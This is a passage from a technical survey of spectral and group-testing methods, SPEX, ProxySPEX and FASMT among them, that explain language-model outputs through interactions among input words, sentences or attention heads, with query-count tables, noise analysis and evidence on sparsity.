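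With t = 5, SPEX can identify a pair despite three wrong answers, but it can identify a five-way term only if all the answers are right. To improve the odds, it also tries changing the least reliable answers, those where the shifted bucket is close to zero.

SPEX accepts a decoded set only if the set belongs in the bucket it came from and its predicted signs closely match the bucket's values. It then averages the sign-corrected values to estimate the set's coefficient, subtracts the term from its bucket in all three groups, and tries to decode the changed buckets. Kang and colleagues call this message passing because estimates go back and forth between buckets and terms. SPEX stops when no bucket yields a new term.

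### The number of queries

SPEX runs the original masks and all p shifted versions in each group, so it makes C · 2^b · (p + 1) queries, or roughly C · 2^b · t · log n. With C = 3 and t = 5, Kang and colleagues list these counts:

| Inputs | Shifts p | Queries, b = 4 | Queries, b = 6 | Queries, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
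| 37–92 | 35 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

At b = 8, going from 11 inputs to 1,992 raises the number of queries by a factor of less than three. The number of large terms matters much more, because twice as many terms need about twice as many buckets and therefore about twice as many queries. SPEX is unnecessary for short inputs. With 14 or fewer inputs, it uses more than 2^n queries at b = 8, so it repeats some masks, and running every mask once would take fewer queries.

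The remaining computation grows roughly in proportion to s · d · n · log n for s terms of degree up to d, rather than n^d. But SPEX still needs tens of thousands of queries. For a text of 1,000 words, the model has to process about 43 million words, including placeholders, to explain a single output. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel, but it can't use early results to choose better masks later. Kang and colleagues suggest adding this ability in future work.

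Li and colleagues prove that about 0.41 buckets per term in each group are enough for their own three-group design when the number of terms is small relative to 2^n. At that ratio, 256 buckets in each group would be enough for about 630 terms. But the proof assumes noise-free buckets and randomly placed terms, and it applies in the limit of large spectra. Kang and colleagues leave the theory of SPEX to future work, so the evidence for it is experimental. On three text datasets, SPEX gave a higher average R² than single-input methods.

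### Fitting trees first

ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it uses a stand-in for the model that is easy to search. The stand-in is a set of gradient-boosted trees, fitted to the model's outputs on masks drawn uniformly at random. Boosting adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones.

We can compute the Fourier spectrum of the trees exactly, without any more model runs. A leaf is a constant. At a question about input i, let g₀ be the function computed by the branch where i is absent and g₁ the one where it is present. Then the function at that question is

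g = (g₀ + g₁)/2 + χ_i · (g₀ − g₁)/2

For the earlier film-review toy tree, g₀ = 1/2 − χ₃/2 and g₁ = 1/2 − χ₂/2. Their average is 1/2 − χ₂/4 − χ₃/4, and (g₀ − g₁)/2 is χ₂/4 − χ₃/4. Multiplying the second expression by χ₁ and adding the first gives the same five terms as before.

ProxySPEX applies this rule from the leaves upwards, adds the spectra of all the trees and keeps the k largest coefficients. It then refits those coefficients to the model's outputs if cross-validation shows that refitting helps. The full spectrum may have many terms, but Butler and colleagues found that about 200 gave practically the same R² on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

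The experiments used between 2n · log₂ n and 8n · log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs. This range follows from the compressed-sensing guideline, assuming the number of terms grows in proportion to n. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for sentiment with the small language model DistilBERT and fivefold for captioning with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Fitting trees takes longer than decoding buckets, which offsets part of the gain. With a slower model, queries take up more of the total time, so the speed-up should be closer to tenfold.

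In a study of 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each query took about 1.7 seconds, so 5,000 queries took roughly two and a half hours. At b = 8, SPEX would need 31,488 queries for the same number of inputs, or about 15 hours.

Random masks also let researchers reuse results from earlier experiments. For their case study of training images, which had 50,000 inputs, Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data. SPEX would have required training new networks on the particular subsets it specifies.

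### Why trees find AND and OR terms

Butler and colleagues attribute the saving to a hierarchy in the spectrum, where large coefficients on big sets usually come with large coefficients on smaller sets inside them. Their measure, the direct subset rate, uses a list of the sets with the k largest coefficients. A set's score is the fraction of the sets formed by removing one of its inputs that are also in the list, and the rate is the average score. For example, if the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three sets score 1. The last scores 1/2, because {1} is in the list but {3} isn't. The rate is 7/8.

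The rates were consistently above 80 per cent in 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. The spectra came from SPEX, run until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the rates don't cover any terms that SPEX missed. Easy cases also raise the rate. A single input always scores 1 if the constant is in the list, so a list with the constant, eight single inputs and a pair of two other inputs has a rate of 90 per cent, even though neither input in the pair is listed on its own. A breakdown by set size would show whether the large sets are hierarchical.

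AND and OR terms are one likely source of hierarchy. Each has non-zero Fourier coefficients on every subset of its inputs, so its own coefficients have a rate of 100 per cent. If a model mostly combines words by AND and OR, we should therefore expect a high rate even if no smaller set has an effect of its own.

This kind of spectrum suits trees, which grow greedily. Each step adds the split that most reduces the error, and each correct split makes the next one easier to find. If the output is a three-way AND, splitting on any one of its inputs explains 1/7 of the variance. When that input is present, the rest is a two-way AND, and splitting on either remaining input explains 1/3 of the variance in that branch. Splitting on the last input then explains all the variance that is left.

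The first clue is much weaker for a wide AND. With ten inputs, each single-input term has only about a thousandth of the variance, so a little noise can hide it. SPEX also does poorly here, because all the coefficients are tiny and more than a third belong to sets of more than five inputs, which are too large for its decoder at t = 5.

*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) uses hierarchy to limit the search in another setting, building interpretable neural networks for tabular data. The method considers single features first, then pairs, then triples. In the paper's experiments, a larger set becomes a candidate only if more than half of its relevant subsets have already passed a strength threshold. This avoids training a separate small network for every possible combination of features, which for 30 features would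 mean 435 networks for the pairs alone.

### A lone XOR

When the output is an XOR, a greedily grown tree has no signal to guide its early splits. If the output is a five-way parity, splitting on one of its inputs leaves the average output the same in both branches and explains none of the variance. The same is true of the second, third and fourth splits. A split on the fifth input explains all the variance on its path, but only after the path has split on the other four. In a finite sample, noise determines the early splits, so the tree finds the right four inputs only by luck.

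Butler and colleagues tested this with a synthetic function made of ten parities, each on five randomly chosen inputs, with no lower-order terms. Boosted trees did poorly on it. They far outperformed LASSO, random forests and neural networks on another synthetic function that also had a coefficient on every subset of those five-input sets. The film review falls somewhere between these cases. In the numerical example, "never" and "fails" have single-word terms as well as a joint one, and the single-word terms can help a tree find the joint term.

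SPEX can find a five-way parity without relying on smaller sets, because the parity is a single large coefficient whose lone bucket is as easy to spot as that of a single word. With t = 5, however, decoding it leaves no room for wrong answers, and a parity of six inputs is out of reach even if every answer is right, because the decoder can correct only five differences. Raising t to ten would remove this obstacle but roughly double the number of queries.

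Replacing the trees in ProxySPEX with another model probably wouldn't help with large parities, because the replacement would still face learning parity with noise, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. The task is to identify a parity from random masks and its outputs on them, when each output has a fixed chance of being wrong. Without noise this is easy, because each example is a linear equation over bits, and slightly more than n random equations usually determine which inputs the parity uses. But solving the equations involves adding them together, so when some outputs are wrong, the errors accumulate until the result is useless.

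Even when some outputs are wrong, a small sample can usually identify the correct parity. For a parity of five inputs out of 100, with 10 per cent of outputs wrong, 100 random masks are almost always enough, because the correct set should agree with about 90 of the outputs and a wrong set with about 50. But finding the correct set this way means checking about 75 million sets of five inputs. For parities of unrestricted size, the best-known general algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time exponential in n/log n, where n is the number of inputs. Cryptographers have designed encryption schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists for this problem.

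The outputs of a deterministic model aren't random in this way, but when we look for one parity, the other terms in the spectrum act much like noise. An exhaustive search may still be possible for small parities. For large ones, any method that relies on random masks has to overcome the same difficulty, whatever proxy it uses.

The difficulty disappears when we can choose the masks. To test whether an input belongs to the parity, we can run two masks that differ only in that input and see whether the output changes. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, independently of each other, the comparison is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A majority vote over 25 random starting masks is wrong about once in 8,000 tries. Testing all 100 inputs from the same 25 starting masks takes 2,525 runs and identifies the whole parity with a probability of nearly 99 per cent, whether it has five inputs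 or 50. Li and colleagues use this kind of majority vote in one version of their algorithm and more efficient codes in another.

Paired masks work because they measure the mean square of the change in output when one input is switched, which a Fourier coefficient does not measure. For an XOR, the average change is zero, but the mean square is as large as it can be. Enouen and Liu define the strength of an interaction by such a mean square, using derivatives. Under their definition, every subset of an interacting set also interacts, even for an XOR, so a level-by-level search that uses this measure can find one. Random masks almost never include the necessary pairs. Among 20,000 random masks of 100 inputs, the chance that any two differ in exactly one input is about one in 10^20.

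### Successors in 2026

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses spectral recovery to find a small set of features that accounts for a model's behaviour across inputs, rather than to explain one output. Its algorithm first computes a sparse approximation of the spectrum. It then measures each feature's influence by summing the squared coefficients of the small sets that contain it, discards features with little influence, and tries every sufficiently small combination of the rest. Because the coefficients are squared, a feature that acts only through a small XOR can still be kept. Like SPEX, the algorithm is named Spectral Explainer, but the two are different algorithms.

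*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extends the tree approach with a method called ProxySHAP. Deep trees can have very many Fourier terms, so ProxySPEX can need a lot of computation to convert them. ProxySHAP computes interaction scores directly from the trees in polynomial time, without going through the Fourier spectrum. It then estimates a correction from the differences between the model's outputs and those of the trees. In the paper's tests across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous most accurate methods, which were ProxySPEX with few queries and KernelSHAP-IQ with many.

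That is a much broader test than SPEX has had. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as highly transferable because it needs only a model's outputs, though it criticizes the SPEX evaluation for covering only a handful of datasets. But the ProxySHAP comparison measures errors in Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores, not whether a method finds the right Fourier terms. ProxySHAP's correction can improve the score of a set someone has chosen to examine, but if the trees miss a five-way XOR, someone still has to think to examine those five inputs.

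## Can AND terms be recovered directly, and what does noise do to them?

SPEX and ProxySPEX describe a model's output with parities, even when the model combines its inputs by AND. For a ten-way AND, this means finding 1,024 tiny coefficients instead of one Möbius coefficient of size 1. Several algorithms find Möbius coefficients directly, using few queries when the model's outputs are exact, but they are much less reliable when the outputs contain small errors.

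### Why random masks suit ANDs badly

Compressed sensing works best when different terms behave differently on random masks. Any two distinct parities meet this condition because they agree on exactly half of all masks, but ANDs of nested sets do not. For example, an AND of nine words and an AND of the same nine plus a tenth differ only on masks that keep the nine and remove the tenth.

Erginbas and colleagues work out the consequences for masks that keep each input with probability p. If we list the values of the two ANDs over many masks, the overlap between the lists (the cosine of the angle between them) is about √p, or 0.71 for p = 1/2. Standard recovery guarantees require an overlap below about 0.41, so p can be at most 0.17. At that value, the nine-way and ten-way ANDs differ on only about one mask in ten million. Raising p to 0.9 makes them differ on one mask in 26, but it also raises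 the overlap to 0.95.

Erginbas and colleagues conclude that one has to choose masks adaptively, based on earlier outputs, but their argument shows only that the standard guarantees fail. Masks that keep 90 per cent of the inputs contain the necessary information, and an earlier algorithm fixes all its masks in advance and decodes the outputs differently.

### Testing groups of inputs

Both approaches borrow from group testing. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed screening soldiers for syphilis by mixing blood samples and testing the mixture, since one negative result clears everyone in the group. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues connect this idea with the Möbius basis. The output on a mask is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets inside it, so removing a group G from the full text deletes exactly the terms that involve at least one member of G, and the difference f([n])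 − f([n] \ G) is the sum of those terms. If the difference is zero, no term involves any input in G, unless the terms cancel.

Suppose a passage has eight sentences. An output rises by 5 when sentences 2 and 3 are both present, and by another 2 when sentence 7 is there as well:

f = 5 · m₂m₃ + 2 · m₂m₃m₇

The two sets are nested, which is the hard case for compressed sensing. The output on the full passage is 7, and removing sentences 5–8 lowers it to 5. This one step separates the two ANDs, because the terms that contain none of those sentences must add up to 5 and the terms that contain at least one must add up to 2.

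The second step uses the group {1, 2, 5, 6}. Removing it leaves sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the output is 0. Removing both groups leaves sentences 3 and 4, and the output is again 0. The four outputs give the sums for four bins of terms.

| Touches 5–8 | Touches 1, 2, 5 or 6 | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| yes | no | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 7 − 5 − 0 + 0 | 2 |

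We drop the two empty bins and search the others. To locate the term worth 5, we start from sentences 1–4 and remove sentences 1, 3 and 4 in turn. Only removing 3 changes the output, so the term contains 3 but not 1 or 4. It must also contain at least one of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and we have ruled out 1, 5 and 6, so it contains 2.

To find the other term, we start from the full passage and remove each sentence except sentence 2, one at a time. We then subtract the known contribution of 5 · m₂m₃ from each output. The remainder is zero only when sentence 3 or 7 is removed. The term must also contain sentence 2, because it includes a sentence from the second group. The whole search takes 14 of the 256 possible runs. In a long text, we would repeatedly halve the groups instead of removing sentences one by one.

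### From one input at a time to adaptive groups

Wendler and colleagues gave an early algorithm of this kind. It starts with a function of no inputs and adds one input at a time. When it adds input i, the value found so far for a set B may belong to B, to B with i added, or be split between the two. Each step therefore checks at most twice as many candidates as the terms already found. For k terms and n inputs, the algorithm needs at most nk − k · log₂ k + k queries, or about 9,400 for 100 terms and 100 inputs. Their main version uses ANDs of removed inputs, but the same method works for ANDs of kept inputs.

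In a test on water networks with 100 possible sensor sites, the algorithm recovered all 2,308 AND terms exactly from 76,000 queries. A Fourier algorithm used 16.5 million queries and still left a small error. These functions are dense in the Fourier basis, so the comparison favours the AND method.

The algorithm of Kang and colleagues fixes all its masks in advance. Like SPEX, it sorts terms into buckets and looks for buckets with only one large term. It then removes further groups of inputs. A lone Möbius term either stays whole or disappears, so a bucket that loses only part of its value must contain several terms. In the Fourier basis, a lone term would instead keep or reverse its sign. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 terms, the algorithm recovered every term from roughly 100,000 masks.

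The proof for this algorithm assumes that the sets with non-zero coefficients are chosen at random, either from all subsets or from those with at most d inputs. The eight-sentence passage doesn't fit this assumption well, because one of its sets contains the other. Kang and colleagues concede that the film review doesn't fit it well either, since words that interact in pairs tend to reappear in important triples.

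In 2026, Erginbas and colleagues introduced two algorithms that don't assume the terms' locations are random. The fully adaptive one, FASMT, follows one bin at a time until it locates a term, then subtracts that term from later outputs and continues. The partially adaptive one, PASMT, fixes its groups of inputs in advance and splits all non-empty bins together, so many queries can run in parallel. It chooses the groups so that, for any d inputs and any other input, some group contains the other input and none of the d. Every input outside a term therefore belongs to a group that contains none of the term's inputs, which rules that input out.

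For s terms of degree at most d, the number of queries grows as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Algorithm | Queries | Choice of masks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | s · n | adaptive | terms don't cancel |
| Kang and colleagues, low degree | s · d · log n | all in advance | random locations |
| PASMT | s · d² · log n | about d² · log n rounds | terms don't cancel |
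| FASMT | s · d · log(n/d) | one after another | terms don't cancel |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly stronger bound for PASMT, with log(n/d) in place of log n. If an output depends on whether 20 particular words out of 100 are all present, the FASMT formula gives 46, compared with about 100 runs for removing each word in turn.

FASMT uses close to the fewest queries possible. There are at least (n/d)^d sets of d inputs, so naming s of them along with their coefficients takes at least s · d · log₂(n/d) bits. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, each output is a whole number between 0 and s² and provides at most 2 · log₂ s + 1 bits. With 100 terms of five inputs each, drawn from 1,000 inputs, any deterministic algorithm therefore needs about 270 queries in the worst case. FASMT's query count grows faster than this lower bound by a factor of log s.

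Erginbas and colleagues tested FASMT on hypergraphs, which are networks whose edges can join more than two points. A query returns the number of edges that lie entirely inside a chosen set of points, so each edge is an AND term with coefficient 1. They used nine digital circuits, with up to 3,719 points and 3,611 edges, and nine metabolic networks, in which each edge joins the chemicals of one reaction. In the largest metabolic network, one reaction involves 331 chemicals, so its AND term would have 2^331 terms in a Fourier expansion.

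On randomly generated hypergraphs, the number of queries grew as the theory predicts for both algorithms. These tests are good evidence that the method works with overlapping sets and very wide ANDs, but weaker evidence about language models, because every edge had a positive weight and every count was exact.

### Terms that cancel

The adaptive algorithms discard a bin when its sum is zero. This is safe only if the terms in the bin can't cancel. Positive weights rule out cancellation, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid it with probability one. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can work without this assumption.

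ORs and XORs violate it even with two inputs. If either of two sentences is enough for the right answer, f = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂. Removing sentence 2 from the full text doesn't change the output, because the +1 coefficient of m₂ cancels the −1 coefficient of m₁m₂. An algorithm that tests sentence 2 first therefore discards both terms and returns f = m₁, which is wrong whenever only sentence 2 is present. For a two-way XOR, the output on the full text is zero, so FASMT stops after one query without finding any terms.

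Two sentences are unlikely to be exactly interchangeable in a trained model, but long texts could plausibly contain sentences that are nearly redundant. Large terms in the same bin can then almost cancel, leaving a sum too small to distinguish from zero.

Wendler and colleagues partly solve this problem by replacing each output with a randomly weighted sum of outputs on neighbouring masks. This multiplies each coefficient by a different random factor, so coefficients that previously cancelled usually no longer sum to zero. The change requires up to n + 1 queries for each original one. In simulated auctions of 98 goods, the plain algorithm used about 3,000 queries for the "local" bidders and had an average relative error of 0.57, while the modified algorithm used about 229,000 and had no error. For the "national" bidders, the modified algorithm used 3.3 million queries and was no more accurate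 than the plain one, probably because those bidders' valuations are not exactly sparse.

### How errors in the outputs spread

Suppose each output has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The formula for the Möbius coefficient of k inputs adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so its error has standard deviation 2^(k/2) · σ. This is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so estimating it from N outputs reduces the error to σ/√N, or about 0.03σ with 1,024 outputs.

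The two errors can't be compared directly, however, because an AND of weight 1 has much smaller coefficients in the Fourier basis. The table compares each coefficient with its error when a text has ten inputs and we run each of the 1,024 masks once. The Fourier column shows the size of the coefficient on the set of all inputs in the AND.

| Effect of weight 1 | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
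|---|---|---|
| single word | 1 ± 1.4σ | 0.5 ± 0.03σ |
| AND of five words | 1 ± 5.7σ | 0.03 ± 0.03σ |
| AND of ten words | 1 ± 32σ | 0.001 ± 0.03σ |

For the single word, the Fourier coefficient is about 23 times larger relative to its error than the Möbius coefficient, because it uses all 1,024 outputs and the Möbius formula uses only two. For the AND of ten, neither basis has an advantage, because with ten inputs the ten-way Möbius coefficient is the Fourier coefficient multiplied by 1,024, and its error grows by the same factor.

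Group testing avoids some of this amplification because it doesn't evaluate the full formula. To check whether a ten-way AND touches a group, it compares two outputs, and their difference has an error of 1.4σ. If σ is 0.1, an AND of weight 1 is about seven times this error. Making the AND's ten-way Fourier coefficient three times its error would take about 94,000 random masks, even if nothing else affected the output. A five-way AND would need about 90.

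But this advantage depends on having few other terms. Suppose a text of 100 words also has single-word effects of 0.05, half positive and half negative at random. Removing 50 words then typically changes the output by about 0.35 even if the AND is absent. No bin is empty any more, so the search needs a threshold to discard anything, and a threshold high enough to ignore these sums may discard real terms. Repeating the queries doesn't help, since a deterministic model returns the same outputs.

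FASMT and PASMT have no guarantee for this case, and Erginbas and colleagues list robustness to noise as an open question. Wendler and colleagues treat coefficients below 0.001 as zero and keep at most 1,000 sets at each step. With these settings, their algorithm approximated a function that probably isn't exactly sparse, and the approximation was good enough to pick small, informative subsets from 357 highway sensors. So approximate sparsity may be enough when the goal is to make a useful choice rather than to recover the exact list of terms.

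*Learning to Understand* proves that a version of its algorithm tolerates noise, but the proof adds noise to the buckets, not to the model's outputs. When there are 2^b buckets, each one is a Möbius coefficient computed from up to 2^b outputs. With 512 buckets, an output error of σ can therefore become a bucket error of about 23σ. The theorem keeps the bucket error fixed as the number of terms grows, which amounts to assuming that the outputs become more accurate.

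### Fourier or Möbius?

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that the Möbius algorithm from *Learning to Understand* fails in practice, which they attribute to its non-orthogonal basis amplifying noise. They switched to parities because these are orthogonal, so small variations in the outputs stay small in the Fourier spectrum. A year later, Erginbas, Kang and Ramchandran, who had all worked on *SPEX*, joined Polito in arguing for ANDs again, because the number of parities needed to represent a conjunction doubles with each input it contains.

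These positions are compatible because they concern different problems. SPEX is designed to find an approximation that scores well on random masks, and its usual settings limit it to sets of at most five inputs. An AND of that size has at most 32 Fourier terms, few enough to accept in exchange for protection against noise. Parities are also the safer choice when an output contains XORs or redundant evidence. FASMT is designed to recover every coefficient of an exactly sparse function, and its advantage is greatest for wide ANDs, exact outputs and effects that don't cancel. Neither method is well suited to a language model with one wide AND and hundreds of small word effects.

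Kang and colleagues usually got a higher R² from LASSO with parities than with ANDs. Parities of up to five inputs span the same functions as ANDs of up to five inputs, so ordinary least squares would fit equally well with either. The difference must therefore come from the LASSO penalty or the way the software solves the problem, and doesn't show that parities can represent the model better.

As a compromise, SPEX fits a surrogate with parities and then uses the conversion formula to write it as a sum of ANDs. Butler and colleagues use this sum to find the r inputs whose removal changes the surrogate's output the most. Each AND becomes a 0-1 variable, constrained to equal 1 exactly when all its inputs are present, so the problem is a linear integer program that standard software can solve. With 200 parities of up to five inputs each, there are at most 6,400 ANDs. Across their datasets, removing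 the inputs chosen this way changed the real model's output more than removing those chosen by LASSO on single inputs.

Converting the surrogate to ANDs doesn't change its output on any mask, but the converted ANDs can mislead when read as an explanation. Suppose the model's output is a single three-way AND, and the surrogate has seven of its eight Fourier terms right but lacks the one for the triple. The surrogate's R² is 0.86, and its AND form has a constant of 0.125, −0.25 for each single input and 0.5 for each pair. None of these seven terms is in the model's output, and the three-way AND is missing from the surrogate.

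Conversion also magnifies errors in the fitted values, because the formula multiplies the Fourier coefficient of a k-way set by 2^k. An error of 0.01 in a five-way coefficient becomes 0.32. Before reporting a three-way AND from a converted surrogate, one can calculate its coefficient directly from the eight masks that keep none, some or all of the three inputs and no others. This takes eight more runs and has an error of 2.8σ.

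## Are the outputs of real models sparse and of low degree?

The algorithms described so far work well only if a few coefficients hold most of the weight. Measurements of trained models suggest that their outputs are approximately sparse on random masks, but most of this evidence comes from small models, and it is weaker for longer inputs.

### Short inputs

With about 20 inputs, we can still run a model on every mask and compute the whole spectrum. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues did this for a tree-based classifier that diagnoses breast cancer, a BERT model that classifies film reviews and another BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions, using ten instances of each task. In every case, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients, less than one per cent, were enough for an R² close to 1. In nearly all cases, coefficients on small sets were sufficient.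 However, thousands of terms are still a long explanation for a text of 20 words.

The experiments in *SPEX* give more detail about degree. Kang and colleagues masked words in film reviews and recorded DistilBERT's sentiment output. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, they masked sentences and measured the probability Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct assigned to its original answer. Besides SPEX, they fitted surrogates with a term for every set of inputs up to a fixed size. By Parseval's identity, raising this maximum size by one increases R² by the share of variance on sets of the new size, apart from fitting errors.

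| Surrogate | Sentiment, 8–15 words | Sentiment, 16–31 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single inputs | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| up to pairs | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| up to triples | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| up to sets of four | 1.00 | not run | 0.84 | not run |
| SPEX | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

In short reviews, single words account for 84 per cent of the variance and pairs for another 12 per cent, so these outputs have low degree. The question-answering outputs are less simple. In the shortest passages, single sentences account for only 38 per cent of the variance, and sets of five or more account for up to 16 per cent.

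That is more than the questions seem to require, since at most three sentences contain the information needed for any HotpotQA answer, and an AND of three sentences has degree three. Part of the excess may come from measuring the output as a log-probability. The model may also use other sentences that repeat the same facts or distract from them.

The model's outputs on the short reviews are of low degree but not sparse. For reviews of 8–15 words, SPEX used an average of 370 terms, or 37 per cent of all possible coefficients. An R² of 1.00 is easy to reach with that many terms.

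### Longer inputs

For longer inputs, the full spectrum is infeasible to compute, so only the surrogate's terms can be counted. The next table gives the average number of terms in the SPEX surrogate and its R² on random masks. The numbers in brackets are the R² of LIME, a widely used method that fits one weight per input. DROP is a set of questions about paragraphs, and answering them requires counting, adding or sorting. Its inputs are words, and the model is again Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

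| Inputs | Sentiment: terms | Sentiment: R² | HotpotQA: terms | HotpotQA: R² | DROP: terms | DROP: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 (0.83) | 108 | 0.87 (0.38) | – | – |
| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 (0.75) | 96 | 0.67 (0.39) | – | – |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 (0.67) | 79 | 0.57 (0.44) | 77 | 0.58 (0.29) |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 (0.66) | 73 | 0.63 (0.53) | 56 | 0.51 (0.30) |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 (0.63) | – | – | 59 | 0.67 (0.43) |
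| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 (0.62) | – | – | 57 | 0.48 (0.43) |
| 512–1,023 | 86 | 0.73 (0.61) | – | – | 36 | 0.55 (0.46) |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 (0.59) | – | – | – | – |

For the longest reviews, 82 parities predict the output on random masks better than a separate weight for each word does. They are a tiny fraction of the at least 2^1,024 possible terms, but so are the terms of any surrogate that a computer can store. The small fractions that Kang and colleagues cite as evidence of sparsity therefore mean little without the R².

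The number of terms also describes the surrogate, not the model. It falls from 370 to 82 as reviews get longer, while R² falls from 1.00 to 0.71. If long reviews had sparser spectra, R² should have stayed high. More likely, SPEX finds fewer of their terms.

SPEX can identify a term only if it stands out from everything else in its bucket, and each group has 256 buckets. Suppose many small terms together hold 20 per cent of the variance and are spread evenly over the buckets. The noise in each bucket then has a roughly estimated standard deviation of √(0.2/256), or about 3 per cent of the output's own standard deviation, and terms of that size or smaller are hard to detect. An R² of 0.8 is therefore compatible with 256 missing terms of exactly that size or a million smaller ones.

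Some evidence suggests that the query budget is part of the problem. In the runs that Butler and colleagues used to measure hierarchy, SPEX reached an R² above 0.9 on reviews of 256 to 512 words, compared with about 0.76 at the standard budget. They also found that about 200 coefficients are enough, by comparing a shortened surrogate with the full spectrum of the fitted trees. This shows that the trees compress well, but not that 200 terms reproduce the language model.

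SPEX also misses some terms that simpler methods find. On HotpotQA passages of 16–31 sentences, a surrogate with all sets of up to three sentences reached 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX. On passages of 32–63 sentences, a surrogate with all single sentences and pairs reached 0.59, against 0.57 for SPEX. The SPEX surrogates also appear to have low degree partly because the decoder usually limits each set to five inputs.

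The longest reviews raise a further doubt because the standard DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the software cut reviews off at that limit, more than half the words in the last group had no effect on the output. The number of words that affect the output would then have stopped growing, which could explain why R² hardly changes between the last two groups.

All these R² values describe text with about half of its inputs missing. Kang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the intact text, removing only a few inputs chosen by each method and measuring how much the model's output changed. For long texts, removing the inputs chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-input methods on all three datasets. In one HotpotQA passage of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way term was exactly the three sentences that human annotators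 had marked as necessary. So the surrogates can find important combinations even when their R² is modest.

Models' internal components interact too. Butler and colleagues compared attention heads in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on history questions as the value function. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a markedly larger share of the fitted spectrum's weight in the deeper layers. Single-head effects alone would therefore describe the early layers better than the late ones.

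### The trolley problem

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling a lever switches the trolley's direction, and the puzzle ends with a warning that pulling it may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must answer true or false to the statement that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time.

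The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values, and the values for the last sentence suggested that it helped the model. SPEX found a negative four-way term on both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, where pulling the lever saves five people. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to that version.

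The four-way term makes this explanation easier to see than four separate word scores do. But the term comes from a single prompt, and a 47-word text has about 178,000 sets of four words. Replacing "trolley" with "train", for example, would test whether the familiar wording causes the error.

Kang and colleagues tested the SPEX explanation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX found negative single-word terms for many words in the last sentence and a strong three-way term on "you haven't yet". Shapley values were positive for many of the words around "pulling" and "lever". Deleting the last sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent. This supports the SPEX result that the sentence lowered accuracy, even though it should make the right answer more obvious. Nearly four in five answers were still wrong, however, so most of the error has another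 cause.

### Newer models, ten words at a time

DistilBERT dates from 2019 and the Llama models above from 2024. Quanshi Zhang's group has since measured AND and OR terms in newer models, but only for very short inputs. Li and Zhang counted about 20 to 80 salient terms per network in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), using networks trained on a range of tasks. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026) reports 50 to 150 per prompt for language models, including four from 2025: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, GLM-Z1-9B and a version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

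Papers in this line of work usually support sparsity with a plot of all the terms in order of size, which drops steeply and then stays close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern across several language models and datasets. It pools the terms from all prompts and divides them by the largest one, so one very large term can make the others look negligible. A thousand terms, each one per cent as large as the biggest, look like zero on such a plot, but if they have the same sign, they add up to ten times the biggest term on the full text.

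A better test is whether the large terms alone reproduce the model's outputs. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3 or 5 per cent of terms matched the output on all masks with little error. Ten inputs give 1,023 possible AND terms and as many OR terms, so 5 per cent is about 100 terms, roughly a tenth of the number of values the function has (1,024). This reduction is modest compared with that for long texts.

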